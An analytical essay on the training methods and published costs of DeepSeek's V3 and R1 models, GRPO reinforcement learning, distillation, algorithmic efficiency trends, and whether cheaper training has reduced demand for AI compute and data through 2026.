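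*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces DeepSeek's design to Google's GShard in 2020 and Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, and notes that DeepSeek published its own version of the method the same month.

### Rewards for correct answers

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, without showing it how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, which needs problems with answers that a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs tests. The model also receives a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer.

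For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which reduces the cost of training.

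If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts gets at least one correct answer in 56% of groups of 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, this falls to 0.16%. The method therefore works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

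But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
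3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

These stages made the model more useful but only slightly better at mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about 2 points more than R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, which tests how well models answer users' requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

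DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples. These were Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### What the published costs cover

DeepSeek based all of its figures on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
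| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training for longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The first three rows add up to V3's $5.576 million, and the last three add up to R1's $294,000. R1's figure leaves out the base model, whose cost is the sum of the first two rows. Including it brings R1's total to about $5.86 million, of which the reasoning stages account for 5%.

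The number of chip-hours is plausible. To do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. This is roughly 35% of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, slightly below the range for other large training runs.

The cost figure in the V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The R1 figure omits trial runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips. DeepSeek has also described early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which improved little. The first developer of the method would have to pay for such failures, but someone copying it can avoid most of them.

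Neither total includes salaries or the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $60 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. That spending supported many projects over several years, so it isn't the cost of V3 either. The rental figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run, but not of the cost of building a company that could do it.

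The two totals also depend on each other. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-series model, and the $10,000 for V3's later training doesn't include the cost of training that model. R1's training used V3 to rewrite solutions and judge answers. Adding the two totals would cover most of this work, but might not cover every model version DeepSeek used.

Much of the surprise at DeepSeek's figures came from comparing them with GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said cost more than $100 million. That is at least 18 times V3's total. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about 6 times V3's. The remaining factor of about 3 must come from cheaper computation or from differences in what the two cost figures include.

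### V3 and the efficiency trend

Efficiency gains are measured in operations, so V3's place on the trend depends on how much computation earlier models needed for similar results. The table compares V3 with two earlier models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which V3 scores 133.1 in Epoch AI's data. The last two columns show how much the compute needed for a fixed ability should have fallen by the time V3 was released if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 or 10 a year.

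| Earlier model | Score | Time before V3 | Compute relative to V3 | Expected fall at 3 times a year | Expected fall at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 126.2 | 21 months | 6 times | 7 times | 61 times |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 5 months | 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

V3 looks like ordinary progress when compared with GPT-4, but like a sudden break when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The Llama comparison partly reflects Meta's conservative design, which used all of the model's parameters for every token.

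V3 also scored higher than both, so the table understates its efficiency. The Llama 3.1 family allows a rough correction, because Meta trained its three models on similar amounts of text with a similar recipe. The score rose by about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the largest, but by only about 4.5 points per tenfold increase between the two largest. At those rates, GPT-4 would have needed 7 to 35 times its compute to match V3. The total efficiency gain is then about 48 to 220 times over 21 months, or 9 to 20 times a year.

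In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho estimates the current pace at a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50, so V3 fits the trend. The calculation is rough because GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate and its score could be 5 points lower or 4 points higher. The range is also so wide that a fairly large break from the trend would still fall within it.

Dario Amodei similarly argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs, with performance close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older. As the head of Anthropic, he had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but the comparison with GPT-4 supports his argument. V3 was new in that a Chinese company had reached this point on the curve and published its method.

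### The value of reasoning training

R1 is harder to place on the trend than V3, because most published estimates of the trend leave out improvements in reinforcement learning and other post-training. OpenAI also has not published how much compute it used to train o1, the reasoning model closest to R1. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, while o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.7.

The increase over V3 was 6.6 points. If scores rose with compute as they did in the Llama 3.1 family, gaining those points from pretraining alone would have taken about 7 to 30 times the compute. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning training was worth about 10 times the pretraining compute on some benchmarks, but this does not apply to every ability. Reinforcement learning helped R1 most in mathematics and programming contests, where programs can check answers. On a test of real software problems,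 R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3.

A month after R1, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far but did not train for reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 2 points below R1, though the two intervals overlap.

A stage that took 5% of the chip hours was therefore worth several times the cost of the whole base model. This was a much larger break than anything in V3's design, and OpenAI had made it first, with o1-preview in September 2024. R1 showed outsiders how little the stage could cost once someone knew it worked.

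The gain has also kept growing. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5, 13 points above the original V3. DeepSeek built it by continuing to train a model from the V3 family, though it used more pretraining text as well as more reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples

Two projects soon showed that a model can learn to reason at length from very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with worked solutions generated by a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip hours. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

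In *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples and also reached 57% on the 2024 AIME. The results are imprecise because that competition had only 30 questions, and s1's improvement from 50% to 57% amounts to two questions.

The s1 team chose its examples from a pool of 59,000 by difficulty, variety and quality. Training on the whole pool took 394 chip hours and produced about the same results as training on the selected examples, while a model trained on 1,000 random examples scored only 37% on the AIME. Careful selection therefore saved a lot of training, but the team first had to collect the pool and run models on it to find the difficult problems.

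The usual reply is that these models had already learned nearly everything they needed. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 1,000 examples would add less than a millionth to that. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3 took. An H100 can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in seven hours, or 140,000 times fewer.

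LIMO contains the best evidence for this reply. Ye and colleagues gave the same examples to an older Qwen model with about as many parameters, pretrained on roughly 3 trillion tokens, and it solved only about 10% of the AIME problems. The newer model had better data as well as more, so the experiment can't show how many tokens are necessary, but it does show that the examples alone were not enough. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesize that a few good demonstrations suffice when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge.

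More examples still help in some cases. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, well above s1 and LIMO, though it also learned from a different teacher. s1 and LIMO established that the last stage of training can use very little data, but they provide no evidence that the total amount can be small.

### New abilities or old ones

The same question arises about reinforcement learning. If it only draws out abilities the base model already has, pretraining limits what this inexpensive stage can achieve, but if it can create new abilities, more of it might replace some pretraining.

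DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, attributes much of the result to potential already present in the base model, V3. V3's training text included a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. Some web pages in that text also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it didn't add such answers on purpose.

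Yue and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds.

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more reliable while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 5 of them with one attempt at each, and about 99 with 100 attempts at each. If reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20, it solves 80 whether it gets one attempt at each or 100.

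Even rewards that carry no information can improve a model. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, and they rarely helped models from other families, which suggests that Qwen had learned useful habits in pretraining that almost any such training would strengthen.

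Other researchers dispute the test that allows many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses include the right one 63% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By this measure, models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their starting models at every number of attempts. Nvidia researchers working on a project called ProRL trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its starting model had failed in every attempt.

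*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles the results. It uses artificial problems, so the researchers know exactly what each model was trained on. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but not out of reach.

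That is what one would expect from GRPO. A problem that the model never solves produces no useful signal, but the model may start to solve it after getting better at slightly easier ones. Long training on suitable problems could therefore build new abilities step by step. Short training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do. Either effect could explain part of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both require pretraining to produce a base model that sometimes succeeds.

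The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because a model that finds a proof once in a million attempts is useless to most people, even if it has the ability in some sense.

### Distillation and direct training

DeepSeek compared two ways of making a small reasoning model from Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, much like R1-Zero, and the other on R1's 800,000 examples.

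| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation also took much less compute. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and the model was trained on them two or three times, which takes around 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute for Qwen's pretraining. In direct reinforcement learning, the model had to generate more than 5 million answers, many of them wrong.

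Training on R1's solutions gives the student much more information than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the student receives little more than a right-or-wrong signal for a long answer. A mathematics example from R1 averages about 6,000 tokens, and each token shows the student what a successful solution looks like at that point. The student is also trained on solutions to problems that it would almost never have solved by itself.

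DeepSeek could write its example solutions only after it had trained V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning to it, at a published cost of more than $5 million. A team that downloads the result pays for none of this, but its model could not exist without that computation, at least with the methods DeepSeek used. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

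Later work weakens the comparison somewhat, because it shows that DeepSeek's 47% was not the limit for models of this size. ByteDance's DAPO project applied improved reinforcement learning to the same Qwen model and reached 50% on the AIME in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which scored 79.5%, about the same as R1 and better than the distilled model. Alibaba credited reinforcement learning, but it started from a model it had already prepared for reasoning and didn't publish the source of the examples it used to do so. All of these projects still relied on a base model trained on 18 trillion tokens.

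R1 does support the narrower claim that a small team with a few chips and a downloaded model can now produce a system that would have been among the world's best at mathematics a year earlier. In September 2024, one company kept the method behind the leading reasoning model secret. By February 2025, university researchers were training weaker versions in under an hour. They relied on models that others had trained at large scale, and could continue only as long as companies kept releasing strong models or allowing others to train on their outputs.

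Large developers also use distillation on their own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then combining them into one model. The combined model generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. It therefore gets detailed corrections for its own mistakes, whereas R1's students were trained only on finished solutions. The developer still has to train every specialist first.

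Synthetic training text creates a similar dependence. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. A model with 30 billion active parameters, a size assumed here for illustration, would need about 6 × 10^23 operations to write that much text, over a quarter of the compute for pretraining the team's largest model. A cost estimate that covers only the final run would leave this work out.

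### Open models of 2026

Few developers have followed DeepSeek in publishing a dollar cost for a whole model. But when they publish the number of active parameters and pretraining tokens, anyone can estimate the number of operations in pretraining. The last column of the table gives their cost at V3's rate of about $1.6 million per 10^24 operations. This is not the actual cost, because chips and their prices have changed.

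| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Operations | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $15.7 million |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (November 2026) | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |

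DeepSeek used its efficiency gains differently in the two V4 models. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek used three times V3's compute to get a stronger model.

Some developers publish training times. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. That comes to about 860,000 chip hours, roughly a third of V3's total, but each B200 is more than twice as fast as the H800s used for V3. Post-training of the largest K2-Horizon model, which followed pretraining and a middle stage, took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

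Li (2026) reports in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. That may be right for final training runs, but it is hard to check without comparable cost accounts from both sides.

The date when a leading closed model first reached an open model's ECI score shows how far behind the open model is. These calculations use Epoch AI scores up to August 2026.

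| Open model | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | o4-mini (April 2025) | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, update (August 2026) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 6 months |

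R1's lag of one month was exceptional, and the later models in the table were 4 to 9 months behind. The lags are approximate, because most scores are uncertain by about 2 points in either direction and the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by 3 to 6 months, but based this on reasoning benchmarks, whereas the ECI combines many kinds of test.

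K2-Horizon was released after the period these data cover. Its largest model ranked first or second on most agentic and coding tests in a comparison with four other open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on one test of using software tools. Its main weakness was expert-level science.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest of the 2026 models in the table and the closest to the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), it came close to the leading models on popular benchmarks, as R1 had, but Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine K3's training compute, which also depends on how many of them each token uses and how much text the model was trained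 on. Still, the developers who came closest to the frontier in 2026 did so with much larger models than R1, even though they could build on everything DeepSeek had published.

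## Whether cheaper training lowers the need for compute and data

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that the world would need fewer chips. Their fear rests on the argument that developers want a fixed level of ability and will buy less compute as that level gets cheaper to train.

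The first premise is well founded, but the second holds only sometimes, because a developer can also use an efficiency gain to build a better model for the same money or to serve many more users.

### Wider access and better models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training: more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The paper measures efficiency as performance per dollar, which includes gains from cheaper hardware as well as better methods. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A developer who wanted only that accuracy could therefore spend over 99% less, and one who still spent $1,000 could train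 a better classifier.

Suppose one developer has $1 million, another has $100 million, and training becomes ten times cheaper. The small developer can now train a model that used to cost $10 million, which the large one could already afford. The large developer can now train a model that used to cost $1 billion, which neither could afford before. Existing abilities become available to more developers, but the large developer still reaches new ones first. Pilz and colleagues took this distinction from Tucker and colleagues, who had applied it to data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

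For some tasks, developers only need a fixed level of ability. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a post office gains almost nothing from a better one, so cheaper training just lowers its costs. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up on tasks where performance is near such a ceiling. Where models compete directly, as in trading, even a slight advantage can be very profitable, so the leader has a reason to keep spending. Software and scientific research look more like trading, since there are still harder problems to give a model.

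### The rebound condition

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this kind of response a rebound. It outweighs the saving if use grows by a larger factor than the cost per unit of use falls. If that cost falls tenfold, for example, total spending triples when use grows 30-fold and halves when use grows fivefold.

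The effect on compute also depends on where the saving comes from. If the tenfold saving comes entirely from methods that need fewer operations, 30 times as much use takes 3 times as many operations. If it comes entirely from cheaper chips, the same growth in use takes 30 times as many operations, because each unit of use still needs as many as before.

Growth in use depends on what customers find worth paying for, so it can be determined only from evidence about demand, not from the theory of learning.

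### Compute since R1

Demand for compute has risen steeply since R1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, with over $1 trillion projected for 2027. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. The company committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

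Higher prices don't explain this growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it grew about fivefold between R1's release and the autumn of 2026. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips.

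In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work, yet companies still bought far more chips. In an informal analysis for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about 10-fold. They caution that the two are hard to compare.

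These figures don't prove that falling costs caused the growth. Models also became more capable, and companies build data centers years before they know how much customers will use them. But the money comes from customers as well as investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Whatever drove the growth, demand for compute has so far risen as training became cheaper, contrary to the prediction that it would fall.

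### Small training runs and large compute bills

Cheaper training may still have reduced the compute used in individual training runs, at least relative to expectations. In the December 2026 article that published Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

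Kaplan's figure is far below the old trend. Redwood Research quoted a growth rate of 4.5 times a year for frontier training compute, though it expected slower growth. Three years of growth at that rate from GPT-4 gives about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, 19 times Kaplan's figure. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of those released in 2026 still hadn't passed 10^26.

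Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks they probably did, and guesses that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 could take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Nesov's earlier guesses about Claude were too high, so this one may also be too high.

Even so, the final training run is a small part of what a company like Anthropic buys. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of $1.6 million per 10^24 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter would pay for about 60 such runs, and the conclusion would hold even if the real price were several times higher. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. The training spending would pay for about 25 such runs, and Anthropic released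 far fewer new base models than that.

Much of the rest probably goes to experiments. Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the big companies use a lot of their compute to find out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains in the same article that a company wants to know it has the right method before it commits to a long and costly run. Efficiency gains therefore depend partly on compute, which fits Kaplan's other remark that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

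AI researchers could make experiments more valuable still. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

If AI systems multiply research labor by 10, progress becomes about 3.5 times faster if compute stays the same and 10 times faster if compute also grows tenfold. A company with plenty of cheap AI researchers therefore has a strong reason to buy chips for them. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute the company would have bought in response. The speedup figures depend on assumed exponents for labor and compute, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

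### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning took a small share of R1's chip hours, but developers have since scaled it up. OpenAI reported that it used 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies already had enough chips to use 30 times as much.

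Khatri and colleagues measured the returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). As training went on, they tested each model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid and about 56% at 10 times that compute. Another tenfold increase adds only about 3 points, bringing it to just under 60%.

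A ceiling like this applies only to one model trained in one way on one kind of problem. A developer who nears it can create further demand by moving to a stronger base model or harder problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the study used more than 400,000 chip hours, and a large mixture-of-experts model overtook a dense model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the RL compute. The saving depended on pretraining the larger model, which took more compute and isn't counted in that figure.

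Nobody knows where performance levels off for leading models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the plateau usually appears so late that few training runs reach it. Several groups therefore fit a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. This law and the one with a plateau both match the measured range almost perfectly, as curves with different irreducible losses do in pretraining. Extrapolations were highly reliable only up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning, so a forecast for 100 times the compute would be mostly guesswork.

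There is good evidence that the spending has produced better models so far. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which draws on Kaplan's article.

Models trained this way also use more compute when people run them, because they get better results by working longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, 30 million tokens would cost $150, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. If the price fell, a customer with many such tasks might buy many more tokens.

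### The case for a smaller role

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that large budgets will eventually give little advantage because the scaling curve flattens. On the published Chinchilla formula, a developer with 10^21 operations gets a loss 0.62 lower than a developer with 10^19. Between 10^26 and 10^28, the same hundredfold advantage lowers the loss by only 0.05. If efficiency gains reach everyone, both developers move down the curve and the smaller one catches up. This argument applies the performance ceiling described by Pilz and colleagues to language models.

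The mathematics is sound for a fixed prediction task, and the paper limits its formal result to that case. The conclusion about ability needs more support, because a small difference in loss could make a large difference in ability. OpenAI, for example, expects transformative abilities from a further fall in loss of less than 0.1. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret and do more reinforcement learning. In late 2025 and 2026, leading open models were still 4 to 9 months behind the best closed ones, so the predicted convergence hadn't happened by then. It could still happen later, which would weaken the case for spending on frontier training but wouldn't reduce the compute needed to run all those models.

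In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with over 22 times as many parameters, within a year. But comparing only parameter counts exaggerates the reduction in compute, which is usually estimated from the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. That is a large efficiency gain in a short time, but it required more than four times as much data.

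Hooker seems right that size alone has become a poor guide to performance, and Kaplan's figures support her. Her argument is weaker as a forecast of total demand for compute, because several alternatives to larger training runs, such as longer reasoning and synthetic data, use a lot of compute themselves.

Investors' fears in the autumn of 2026 differed from those of January 2025. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed a sell-off in early November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Companies might cut spending because revenue disappoints, even if every model still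 needs as much compute as before.

The evidence on whether financing will limit compute growth is mixed. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. But by early December, Radar Digital was describing OpenAI's revenue as stagnant and reporting a forecast that the company would burn $45 billion in cash. If revenue tripled in the year to August but stalled by the end of the year, the earlier growth is a poor basis for a five-year forecast.

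### Data

Some methods that save compute need more data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about a quarter less pretraining compute than DeepSeek-V3 but more than twice as much text. Its 32 trillion tokens come to about 2,500 per active parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Chinchilla used all its parameters for every token.

People learn language from far less data than language models do. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. V3 trained on the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many words. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see, touch and act, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. But blind children learn to speak fluently, and the human genome can hold less than a gigabyte, which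 is too little for much knowledge about the world but could be enough for a very good learning method.

Children therefore give something like an upper bound on how much text is needed to learn language. They don't show how to build a learner that needs this little text, or that such a learner could also know as many facts as V3.

The gap in compute between people and models may be much smaller than the gap in data. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, with plausible values about 100 times higher or lower. At that rate, 20 years would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of V3's total. A model that needed as little data as a person might therefore still take a lot of compute to train.

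#### New, repeated and synthetic text

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training a model once on all 300 trillion, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, far more than current runs use. Developers will run out of new text sooner if they keep training small models on a lot of text, or if they discard most of the available text as low quality.

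*Back to the future*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Hashimoto, starts from the fact that compute has been growing much faster than data. It presents experiments by Kim, Kotha and colleagues on what a developer with unlimited compute could do with a fixed amount of text, in this case only 200 million tokens. When models were trained repeatedly on this text in the ordinary way, increasing their size beyond about 600 million parameters brought no further benefit. Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual made larger models useful again, and the estimated loss for a model of unlimited size was 3.43.

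Training several models separately and averaging their predictions did better. The estimated loss fell to 3.34 with an unlimited number of models of a fixed size, and to 3.17 when model size was also unlimited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate that their baseline would need about five times as much data to match the full method. Both loss figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, but the gains persisted in experiments with up to about 1.7 billion tokens.

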